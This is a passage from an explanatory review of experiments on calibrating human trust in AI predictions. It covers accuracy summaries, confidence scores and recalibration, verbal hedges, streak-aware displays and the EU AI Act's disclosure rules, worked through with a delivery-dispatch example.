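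Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a person switches if she thinks the AI is more likely to be right than she is. Disclosing the AI's accuracy can therefore change her decision only if her own accuracy lies between the accuracy she expected and the accuracy she learns. For example, someone who is right 35% of the time and expects the AI to be right 60% of the time will stop switching if she learns its accuracy is 20%, but will keep switching if she learns it is 60%.

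To test this, the researchers asked participants how many of the five guesses they thought the AI had got right. Estimates from participants who hadn't seen the score were well above the weaker AIs' actual scores. This question measures perceived accuracy, but it can't show how well disclosure corrects beliefs, because participants who were shown the score had already read the answer.

The disclosure was also unusually relevant. It covered exactly the five cases that participants were deciding, so they didn't have to wonder whether an old record applied to new cases. No dispatcher will have such a summary, since a firm that knew how many of today's predictions were right wouldn't need the tool. Summaries used in practice are therefore likely to help less than the one in the experiment.

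Behzad and colleagues compared showing an AI's overall accuracy with also showing its accuracy for similar cases. Their 272 participants judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked without the AI. The others saw its prediction, either by itself or with one of three additions: a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time, a confidence score, or the overall 80% together with the AI's accuracy for similar people. To find similar people, the researchers trained a second model to sort cases by how likely the first was to be wrong.

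Average scores on the 40 paid cases were 78.0% without the AI, 79.0% with its bare predictions, 79.6% with the overall figure, 81.5% with figures for similar cases and 82.5% with confidence scores. Only the last two were significantly better than working alone, and comparisons with the group working alone are weaker than the rest because the researchers recruited that group separately. The 2.5-point gain from adding figures for similar cases to bare predictions could be chance. All participants learned the right answer after every case, including ten practice cases, so the overall figure may have added little they couldn't see for themselves.

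The effect on whether people agreed with the AI was clearer. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's errors so that the confidence score and the figure for similar cases were below 80% on half of them, a useful warning, and misleadingly high on the other half. The table shows how much each addition multiplied the odds of agreeing with the AI, compared with seeing only its prediction.

| Addition to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
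|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence score | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar cases | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall figure is the same for every case and, as expected, made people agree with the AI a little more in all cases. The figure for similar cases helped them tell good predictions from bad ones when it was informative, and made them more likely to accept an error when it wasn't. Behzad and colleagues suggest that it worked slightly better than confidence scores, but the two did not differ significantly on the AI's errors. Agreement also overstates reliance, because participants didn't record their own answer first. The study measured scores, agreement and reported trust, but not how accurate people thought the AI was.

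A summary can also describe the conditions in which a tool fails. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 predictions from an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, one saw confident examples, one saw unconfident examples, and one saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. For each prediction, participants rated their trust and estimated its accuracy.

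Accuracy estimates averaged 72%. They differed significantly between the group that learned about the limitation and the group with no examples, which Ventura and colleagues take as partial support for disclosing limitations. But the first group had also seen examples. The cleaner comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the warning, and that difference was not significant. The warning may have had an effect of its own, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

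Ventura and colleagues also report that the particular set of 15 cases people saw explained about a third of the variation in the distance between their estimates and various measures of the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. They infer that people noticed the quality of the predictions they saw. A simpler explanation is that the AI's accuracy differed from set to set, so the distance would have varied with the set even if everyone had answered 72%. Participants also never learned the true diagnoses, so it is hard to see how they could have observed the AI's accuracy. This may also explain why their estimates didn't improve over the 15 cases.

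Participants' trust in a prediction and their estimates of its accuracy correlated at 0.87, so many of them may have treated the two questions as one.

None of these experiments compared a percentage with a count for the same tool. Bhattacharya and colleagues gave both at once, and the others gave percentages. A count shows how much evidence there is, whereas 80% could mean 16 of 20 or 160 of 200. But people pay little attention to sample size, so many readers may treat those two counts alike unless the display also gives a range. None of the experiments showed participants a confidence interval or an analogy, such as a comparison with a familiar weather forecast. Yin and colleagues recommended in 2019 that designers convey the uncertainty in figures from a few cases, and that researchers study ways of putting accuracy in context.

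### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers of high-risk systems to declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Systems classed as high-risk include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 15 also requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life.

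Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the accuracy against which the provider tested and validated the system and which can be expected in use, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on. If a delivery tool counted as high-risk, which it probably would not, a provider in the dispatcher's position would have to mention a known weakness on rural routes.

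Neither article requires the provider to give the number of test cases, the period they cover or a confidence interval. The instructions are for the deployer, usually the organisation that uses the system, so an employee who works with it every day may never see them.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

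## Confidence shown with each prediction

A performance summary gives the dispatcher one figure for all her deliveries, while confidence scores give her a separate figure for each. Her screen might show "on time, 95%" for one parcel and "on time, 60%" for the next. If the scores are accurate, she can accept the first prediction and look into the second. The scores should also affect how she reacts to a wrong prediction, since predictions with 60% confidence ought to be wrong fairly often.

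### Where the number comes from

Many prediction models produce a probability as their last step. A model that predicts late parcels combines data on the route, the weather and the driver into a single score, then converts that score into a probability of lateness between 0 and 1. If that probability is 0.05, the screen shows "on time, 95%".

Language models produce text, so getting a confidence score from them takes more work. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the reply "true". Other researchers ask the model for a percentage, or ask it the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites a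 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues in which this last method had an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks.

Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give very different scores for the same prediction. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24. GPT-4.1 picked the right piece 53% of the time. The probability it gave to its choice as it answered averaged 97%, but when the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, the probability for its choice averaged 55%. When they added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the uncertainty in even these separate estimates barely changed.

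### Checking and correcting the scores

To check its tool's scores, the firm has to compare them with results. Suppose the tool shows only three levels of confidence, and the firm sorts its 200 checked deliveries by level.

| Confidence shown | Deliveries | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 88 | 88% | 7 points |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 40 | 27 | 67.5% | 7.5 points |

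A reliability diagram plots the share right against the confidence shown, so that calibrated scores fall on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of cases in group k and N is the total. For the delivery tool, ECE is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 6.5 points. Most real scores can take any value, so the firm would first have to divide them into bins, such as 50% to 60%, and its choice of bins would affect the ECE.

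ECE ignores the direction of the gaps. This tool is overconfident at 95% and 80% but underconfident at 60%. ECE also counts gaps caused by chance, so even perfectly calibrated scores would have an ECE of about 3 points, on average, in a sample like this one. It can also miss errors within a group of predictions that share a score. Suppose 90 of the deliveries at 95% were in the city, where the tool was right on 84, and ten were rural, where it was right on four. Changing the score to 88% would make it correct for the group as a whole but leave it 48 points too high for the rural deliveries.

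The simplest correction, called binning, replaces each score with the share of predictions in its group that were right, so the dispatcher would see 88%, 75% and 67.5%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes several others. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts old scores into new ones. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never slopes down, which makes it more flexible but also more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With two possible outcomes and a constant of 2, a score of 95% becomes 81%. The firm should fit any of these corrections on one set of cases and test it on another.

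By this measure, recalibration works very well. Isotonic regression cut a rain-forecasting model's ECE from 8.9 points to 0.8, and a loan model's from 6.4 to 0.6. The models' accuracy hardly changed.

### Calibrated scores that miss the errors

After binning, the delivery tool's ECE on the 200 deliveries is zero, but the dispatcher is no better at finding the tool's errors. The predictions are in the same order of confidence as before, so the AUC is still 0.64. If she double-checks the 40 deliveries with the lowest score, she will catch 13 of the 40 errors. Another 12 errors have the highest score, and she will probably let them through.

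The puzzle study had the same problem with a real model. Temperature scaling, with a constant of 16.5, cut the ECE of GPT-4.1's raw scores from 44 points to 16. The AUC was only 0.64 before scaling and fell slightly to 0.62. A correction that moves scores up or down without changing their order can't improve the AUC. Improving it requires information that the scores don't yet reflect, such as whether a route is rural.

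### Learning to read a miscalibrated score

Recalibration would matter less if users could learn from experience that predictions marked "95%" are right 88% of the time. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn this. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only clue.

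The AI was right half the time in every group, but the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy. The table gives the typical confidence in each group, converted from the study's log-odds, and the share of participants' judgements that were right.

| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Judgements right, trials 1–10 | Judgements right, trials 41–50 |
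|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People who saw the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, so they had not simply become more sceptical.

The reversed scores were much harder. Participants started out below chance because they took high confidence as a good sign, and in the last 20 trials 44% of them still got no more than 60% of their judgements right. In the other groups, fewer than 15% did that badly. The cut-off is rough, since someone guessing would beat it about one time in eight.

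Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people convert the AI's confidence c into a perceived chance v that it is right:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Baseline trust, b, is the log-odds a person gives the AI of being right when it shows 50% confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly her trust responds to the confidence shown. If w is zero, she ignores the displayed confidence, and if w is negative, she treats high confidence as a bad sign. Participants started with averages of about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took a displayed 50% to mean about 65% and a displayed 90% to mean about 89%.

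After each trial, the model compares the result g (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with v, and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the surprise:

b increases by α_b × (g − v)

w increases by α_w × (g − v) × log[c / (1 − c)]

The learning rates α_b and α_w can differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose a typical participant sees the overconfident AI make an error at 90%. The surprise is 0 − 0.89. With that group's average learning rates after errors, 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. She now takes 90% to mean 82% and 50% to mean 55%. One confident error has lowered her opinion of the AI at every level of confidence. A correct answer at 90% would have changed b very little, because she already expected the AI to be right.

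In the reversed group, the people who failed to learn ended with an average w of 0.01. Li and Steyvers call them resistant to changing their initial beliefs, but these participants had also started with a positive w, so by the end they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign. Unlike the successful learners, they had not come to treat it as a bad sign.

This is good evidence that people can correct for a biased score, though the conditions made it unusually easy. With an AI that is right half the time, 50 trials contain about 25 errors to learn from. A tool that is right 80% of the time would make about ten, and its users would have less reason to study the scores because they could be right 80% of the time by accepting every prediction. Participants also had no other cue, whereas a dispatcher has her own knowledge of the roads, which might help her spot errors or distract her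 from the score. Finally, everyone got instant feedback. Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback were no less willing to follow an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, and learning what a score means at each level is harder than noticing a run of errors.

The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones far better than real scores do. An ideal observer could have judged correctly 97% of the time whether the AI was right, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99. With an AUC of 0.64 or even 0.79, many errors come with high confidence and many correct answers with low confidence, so users learn less from each result about how to read the score.

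### Confident errors

A miss at high confidence should lower a user's trust in a tool more than a miss at low confidence. Suppose the dispatcher suspects that the tool is right only 70% of the time when it shows 95%. If her suspicion is correct, a miss at 95% is six times as likely as it would be if the score were calibrated (30% against 5%). Now suppose she suspects that the tool is right only half the time when it shows 60%. If that is correct, a miss at 60% is only 1.25 times as likely as it would be with a calibrated score (50% against 40%).

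In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured how confident errors affect user trust over a longer series of questions. Participants saw 60 made-up questions with a simulated AI's answers and confidence scores. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the result. One group saw normal scores throughout. Another saw normal scores for ten questions, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then normal scores for the last 45 questions.

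The group that saw confident errors bet 5 cents on average and made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the normal group. A third group, which instead saw five correct answers with low confidence, also bet less, but the drop was smaller. The harm to earnings was more similar in these two groups. After the unusual questions, people gained about 5.2 cents per question in the normal group, 4.2 after the unconfident correct answers, and 4.0 after the confident errors.

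Dhuliawala and colleagues report that trust recovers very slowly. In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, participants who saw five were still betting less after the 40th question than those who saw none (5.3 cents versus 6.8). But their decisions were almost as accurate by then (90% right versus 92%). They had largely relearned how to read the scores and still hesitated to bet on their judgment. This seems reasonable, because nobody had told them that the AI's confident errors had stopped. A single confident error had no clear lasting effect on bets (p = 0.24).

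Confident errors on one kind of question also lowered bets on the other. When the confident errors were all on mathematics questions, or all on trivia, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that kind of question and by 0.5 cents on the other.

The bets show how sure people were of their own decisions, including decisions that the AI was wrong, so they don't measure how accurate people thought the AI was. The confidence scores again separated right answers from wrong ones better than is typical. In normal operation, answers with confidence above 55% were always right and answers below 45% were always wrong. A person who accepted every answer above 45% would have been right 91% of the time, about the same as the normal group.

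### Whether users notice better calibration

Nizri and colleagues compared a model's original scores with recalibrated ones in two experiments. In one, 150 people saw 20 forecasts of the chance of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the model's estimate of the chance that a borrower would repay. After each case, they learned the outcome and rated their trust in the model. Each experiment divided its participants among five versions of the scores, so only 30 to 35 people saw each version.

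Recalibration did not significantly change people's trust or how closely their decisions tracked the scores. Only deliberately altered probabilities made decisions track the scores more closely.

The experiments don't show that calibration is unimportant, because they did not measure its benefit. When forecasts are calibrated, a person who acts on "30%" faces a 30% risk. The experiments also did not ask people how accurate they thought the model was. The original rain scores were off by an average of 9 points, which over 20 forecasts adds up to fewer than two rainy days more or less than the scores implied, too few for anyone to notice reliably. The correlation between scores and decisions measures only how consistently people followed the scores. Someone who cancels more readily as the stated chance of rain rises will show a high correlation even if every forecast is 20 points too high.

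### Numbers, words and pictures

A designer can show the same confidence score as a number, a phrase, a frequency or a picture. A number lets users set their own threshold. A dispatcher with a spare van might check every prediction below 90%, while a colleague without one might check only those below 60%. In *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, a summary of research on weather forecasts, Joslyn (2021) reports that figures such as "30% chance" help people tell which situations call for precautions. She adds that the benefit does not depend on higher education, but that the format has to suit the decision.

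Words are less exact but fit naturally into a written answer. Steyvers and colleagues had language models begin their answers with versions of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The 179 people who read these answers rated them more likely to be right when the wording was more confident. They also rated answers with longer explanations more likely to be right, though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that contained only the expression of confidence.

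In that experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that matched confidence, the researchers kept only the judgements in which the two happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, than estimates based on the models' ordinary explanations. The result is encouraging but simulated, because nobody used a system whose wording consistently followed its confidence. Users of such a system might do better than the simulation suggests, since they could learn to rely on the wording, or worse if they stopped noticing it.

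Small changes in wording may also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

A frequency, such as "right on 27 of 40 deliveries with this score", also gives the number of cases, but none of these experiments compared frequencies with percentages.

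Visual displays can show which parts of an answer are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw an uncertainty bar for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a number for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red. People could also search the web or follow links before they decided.

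Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% in the group that saw no uncertainty, possibly because most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so most of the text looks reliable. A word's probability is also a poor guide to truth, because a model may split probability between two words that mean the same thing.

The diagram did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but those who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that such displays replace independent checks. Some of the skipped searches may have been unnecessary, however, because people who saw the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right.

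No display significantly changed how many questions people got right or how confident they were in the AI's answers. The three designs had different effects in the experiment, but it can't show that the level of detail caused them, because the designs also differed in visual form and in the source of their figures. The shading used word probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used figures that the model generated when prompted.

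### Picking out errors or doubting everything

A display can reduce acceptance of wrong answers by making people doubt every answer. Researchers have to compare how often people accept right answers and wrong answers to tell whether the display helps them pick out errors.

Poelitz and colleagues did this with 210 people, who read recorded exchanges from the puzzle. Taking the position of the person giving instructions, they rated how likely it was that the AI had chosen the intended piece, then decided whether to accept its move. One group saw only the AI's usual message, which often just repeated the instruction. A second also saw a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. A third saw the description and sometimes a hedge, a phrase expressing doubt, which the researchers added to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. For a fourth group, the AI's own stated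 uncertainty determined where the hedges went. A fifth saw the usual message and the board itself.

The table sets these results beside those for the medical questions.

| Study and display | Accepted when AI right | Accepted when AI wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poelitz and colleagues: usual message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Description, hedges placed on known errors | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
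| Description, hedges placed by AI's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Usual message, board visible | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: no uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 31 points |
| Bar for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| Figure for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 30 points |
| Doubtful words shaded | 89% | 57% | 31 points |

People who saw well-placed hedges accepted less than half as many wrong moves as people who saw only the usual message, and nearly as many right ones. About half of that improvement came from the description, which states no confidence level but let people compare the piece with the instruction and see the mistake. The further drop in accepted wrong moves from the hedges was borderline significant (p = 0.049).

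The AI's own hedges did not help. They made people less willing to accept both wrong moves, where acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, and right ones, where it fell from 87% to 49%. The hedges were barely related to errors. 69% of hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves in the study, so random hedges would have done almost as well. A score with a higher AUC might be useful. But a firm that adds hedges to its tool without first checking that they mark the errors could lower acceptance of good advice for little benefit.

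For the medical questions, none of the displays widened the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers. Shading the words raised acceptance of both by about 6 points. The bar seemed to narrow the gap, but the displays did not differ significantly in their effect on it. Confidence scores did widen the gap in the income-prediction experiment by Behzad and colleagues, but only for errors with low scores.

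The puzzle study also measured perceived accuracy, since the average of people's ratings is the share of moves they expected to be right. The actual share was 36%. The average rating was 78% with the usual message, 67% with the description, 56% with well-placed hedges and 62% with the AI's own hedges. The last three displays brought beliefs closer to the truth than the usual message did, but still left them at least 20 points too high. The AI's own hedges corrected the average slightly more than the description alone, even though people who saw them were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones.

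### Stated probabilities and trust after a miss

People may also stop heeding weather forecasts after a few misses. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had people use forecasts of the overnight low temperature to decide whether to salt roads against ice. Participants trusted the forecasts less when the errors were large. Including uncertainty in the forecasts led to better decisions and reduced the effects of error.

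In a related experiment on false alarms, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, added advice from a decision aid, which makes the task more like using a decision-support system. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the 354 participants became moderately less willing to take precautions as false alarms increased.

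LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, suggest that stating uncertainty might protect trust because a forecast that gives a range seems correct whenever the outcome falls inside it, even if the outcome differs from the single most likely value. For example, a temperature of −1°C makes a forecast of 1°C seem wrong, but not a forecast of −2°C to 4°C.

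This reasoning applies best to tools that predict quantities. If the delivery tool showed an arrival time of "2:10 to 2:50", the prediction would count as correct for a parcel that arrived at 2:45. The reasoning applies less well to "on time, 80%", because the tool still predicts one outcome, and the dispatcher can mark it wrong. She has to remember that one in five such predictions should fail. A forecast of a "20% chance of late arrival" might make that easier, since it doesn't say which outcome will happen, but these experiments did not test it with an AI.

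The weather experiments measured trust and decisions, but not whether people's estimates of a forecaster's accuracy became more correct. People also have long experience of weather forecasts and expect them to be uncertain, while many of the users Jones and colleagues studied readily followed an AI before it had any record. Finally, a stated probability can make a miss more excusable only if it was low enough. Of the delivery tool's 40 errors, 13 came with a score of 60%, which gave the dispatcher fair warning. Another 12 came with a score of 95%, which makes those misses look worse.

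## Displays that put streaks in context

After her tool misses four deliveries in a row, the dispatcher can look up its overall accuracy and its confidence in each prediction, but neither shows her how unusual the run is. Herold and colleagues suggested streak-aware displays that would show this, but no published experiment appears to have tested one with an AI. The four designs in the table are therefore proposals that apply standard statistics to the dispatcher's record. Over her last 20 deliveries, the tool got 13 of the first 16 right and then missed the last four.

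| Design | Input | Calculation | Text on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long record beside the recent one | All results, with the last 20 kept separate | Two counts that don't overlap | "Right on 13 of the last 20 deliveries, and on 147 of the 184 before them (80%)." |
| Expected range | Long-run accuracy and the number of recent cases | Binomial distribution, cut to about the middle 95% | "Right on 13 of the last 20. A tool with 80% accuracy usually gets 13 to 19." |
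| Change alert | Each result as it arrives, and the size of drop that matters | CUSUM score, with an alarm at 11 points | "Errors have been unusually frequent since Tuesday. Accuracy may have fallen." |
| Errors against stated confidence | Confidence and result for each recent prediction | Sum of the stated chances of error | "7 errors in the last 20. The confidence scores implied about 4." |

### From the record to the screen

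Placing the long record beside the recent one takes the least work, but the dispatcher still has to judge whether 13 out of 20 is far from 80%.

The expected range makes that judgement for her. If a tool has accuracy p, the chance that it gets exactly k of n cases right is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the chances for 0 to 13 right add up to 8.7%. So a tool that is still 80% accurate will get 13 or fewer right in about 9% of 20-case windows, and in a firm of 50 dispatchers, about four should have a recent record this bad. The chance of 12 or fewer is 3.2% and the chance of a perfect 20 is 1.2%, so the range from 13 to 19 covers about 96% of windows. The dispatcher's 13 is just inside it.

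The range has to be wider if the earlier record is short. If the firm had checked only 20 earlier deliveries and found 16 right, a fair range for the next 20 would be about 12 to 20 right. The range also depends on the mix of cases, and becomes 11 to 17 if ten of the last 20 deliveries were rural.

The change alert doesn't need a fixed window. If the score started at zero, the four misses would not trigger an alert set at 11 points, but two more in a row would. The alert message should suggest something to check, such as whether the vendor has just updated the model or whether the recent deliveries were mostly rural.

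### Judging a run by the confidence that came with it

A prediction with 95% confidence should be wrong 5% of the time, so it adds 0.05 to the expected number of errors. Suppose that eight of the dispatcher's last 20 predictions carried 95% confidence, six carried 80% and six carried 60%. The scores then imply 8 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.4 = 4 errors, but the tool made seven. If the scores are calibrated and the cases are independent, the chance of seven or more errors is about 7%.

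The same reasoning applies to the run of four misses, whose probability depends heavily on the stated confidence. If each prediction carried 55% confidence, the chance that all four would be wrong is 0.45⁴, or about 4%. If each carried 95%, it is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. The two runs would look identical on a chart that marks only right and wrong.

A run of four misses is more likely to appear in a longer record. In 100 predictions with 55% confidence, the chance of at least one such run is about 91%, so it is no cause for concern. In 100 predictions with 95% confidence, the chance is only about 1 in 1,700, so a dispatcher who sees one should suspect that the scores are too high or that the four errors had the same cause, such as a closed road.

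But the tiny probability depends heavily on calibration. In the firm's checks, predictions marked 95% were right 88% of the time. At that rate, the chance of four misses in a row is about 1 in 4,800, or 33 times what the scores imply. Across all 200 checked deliveries, the scores implied 33 errors and the tool made 40. A display that used the original scores would tend to show more errors than expected even if nothing had changed, so the firm should recalibrate the scores first.

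The count can also look normal when accuracy has fallen. Suppose the dispatcher moves to a route with only rural deliveries, and the tool correctly lowers its confidence to 50%. Ten errors in 20 would then match the scores exactly, although accuracy has dropped from 80% to 50%. This display checks only whether the tool's confidence is right, so a user who also wants to know how accurate the tool is needs one of the other displays.

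### How these displays could mislead

An expected range can reassure people during a real decline. If a tool's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, 77% of 20-case windows would still fall within the expected range of 13 to 19 correct predictions. A longer window helps only partly. With 100 cases, the range for an 80% accurate tool is about 72 to 87, and a tool that had fallen to 70% would still land inside it 38% of the time. "Within the normal range" is therefore a poor choice of words. A result of 13 out of 20 is within the range, but it is 3.4 times as likely from a tool with 65% accuracy as from one with 80%. The screen could give both facts, though this would make the message longer.

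False alarms add up when many people have alerts. An alert set at 11 points gives a false alarm about once in 1,050 cases. If 50 dispatchers each handle 20 deliveries a day and each has a separate alert, the firm will get about one false alarm a day. If real drops come once in 10,000 cases, there will be nine or ten false alarms for each real drop. People may then stop responding, as participants in LeClerc and Joslyn's weather experiment did to a moderate extent. The firm could instead run one alert on everyone's combined results, which would find a general drop sooner but could miss a problem at a single depot.

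Whoever chooses how many past predictions a display covers can make the tool look more or less accurate. The dispatcher's tool has been right on none of the last four deliveries, 65% of the last 20 and 78% of all 204. A vendor would prefer to show the last figure. The vendor could also restart the record with each software update, so that even a minor update would erase a bad month. To prevent that, the firm should keep showing results from earlier versions, with the date of each update.

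Even a fairly chosen window can make the accuracy figure move in odd ways. If the tool gets 13 of the next 16 deliveries right, its recent record will still be 13 out of 20, because the four earlier misses are still in the window. If it then gets four in a row right, each will replace one of those misses, and the figure will jump from 65% to 85%. An 80% accurate tool gets any given four in a row right 41% of the time, so the jump is very weak evidence that the tool has improved.

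A display that explains a run has to draw attention to it. People tend to look for patterns in a row of ticks and crosses, and a caption about chance may not stop them. In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (Protte, Fahr and Quevedo, 2020), participants controlled a simulated surveillance drone and decided how many times to circle each road junction for another photograph. Whether another photograph added information was random and independent of earlier rounds. People given immediate feedback on each result still misread random runs in a way that favoured their hopes, and Protte and colleagues suggest that frequent feedback can make decisions worse.

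Those participants were judging the prospects of their own flights, so wishful thinking may have affected them more than it would have if they were judging someone else's tool. A cautious designer could still show counts without the order of results, but when hard cases arrive together, the order could help the dispatcher recognise a bad batch.

### Overall records shown beside a streak

Braga and Jacinto (2024) ran the closest test of showing a long record beside a recent run. In the three studies in *May the intentional candidate win*, they asked people to act as managers and predict whether a salesperson would close the next deal. In the first study, 198 people saw three records of ten negotiations. Each record had five successes and five failures, and ended with three successes in a row. Some participants also learned the salesperson's overall success rate.

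People who didn't know the overall success rate predicted another success 62% of the time. Those told the rate was 90% did so 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those told it was 50% and 38% for those told it was 10%. The overall rate affected predictions, though the predictions of people told 50% did not differ significantly from those of people who didn't know the rate.

It is hard to say whether these predictions were too high or too low, because participants had good reason to doubt the stated rate. A salesperson who closes 90% of deals, or 10%, would close exactly five out of ten only about once in 670 tries, and participants saw this happen three times.

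The second study is more informative about streaks because it compared records that ended in a run of successes with records that alternated between success and failure. All the records had five successes. The 152 participants predicted success after 57% of the streaky records and 33% of the alternating ones. The gap was larger among people who didn't know the overall rate than among those told it was 90% or 50%, as we would expect if a long record makes people pay less attention to a short run. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.017 for the two comparisons.

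The third study did not replicate this result. In it, 95 management students each used a scale from 1 to 7 to judge three kinds of candidate, whose success rate was 80%, 20% or unknown. They again expected more success after a streak, but the effect was no larger when the rate was unknown. Braga and Jacinto suggest that seeing all three kinds of candidate made the missing rate stand out, which made students more cautious about candidates without one. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and they had not preregistered the studies.

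A similar display might work for AI, even though Braga and Jacinto's explanation of why people expect streaks to continue would apply poorly to software. They argue that people expect a successful streak to continue when they think the person intended it. But perceived intention accounted for only about 15% of the difference in predictions between the 90% and 10% groups, so most of that difference may not depend on intention.

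None of the studies included a run of failures, which is the more serious gap. Braga and Jacinto cite earlier work in which people thought bad runs were less likely to continue than good ones, so a display that works for good runs may not work for bad ones. Participants also answered questions about the next deal rather than the salesperson's success rate, and they were told the overall rate but not the number of deals it was based on.

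In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 participants chose the better of two meals for someone with type 2 diabetes, with advice from an AI that was right on about 78% of questions across the study. Eighteen of them saw a chart comparing the AI's past right and wrong answers with their own. These eighteen people's ratings of the AI's accuracy did not change significantly between the start and the end. The paper's text gives this group the figures that its results table gives another group, and vice versa, but neither set shows a significant change.

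This is weak evidence that such charts fail, because the researchers chose a sample size that could detect only a large effect, and a rating scale can't show whether beliefs moved closer to 78%. The chart also didn't show an expected range or compare a recent run with a longer record. One participant said the chart gave them "a visual 'faith' in the AI", which suggests that a record can reassure people without helping them judge accuracy.

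### Trends, ranges and timely cues

Pilots have tested a display that shows how a system's confidence changes over time. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability. The other half also saw continually updated information about its confidence. A presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, describes this as a "confidence trend display" with both the current level and its recent history.

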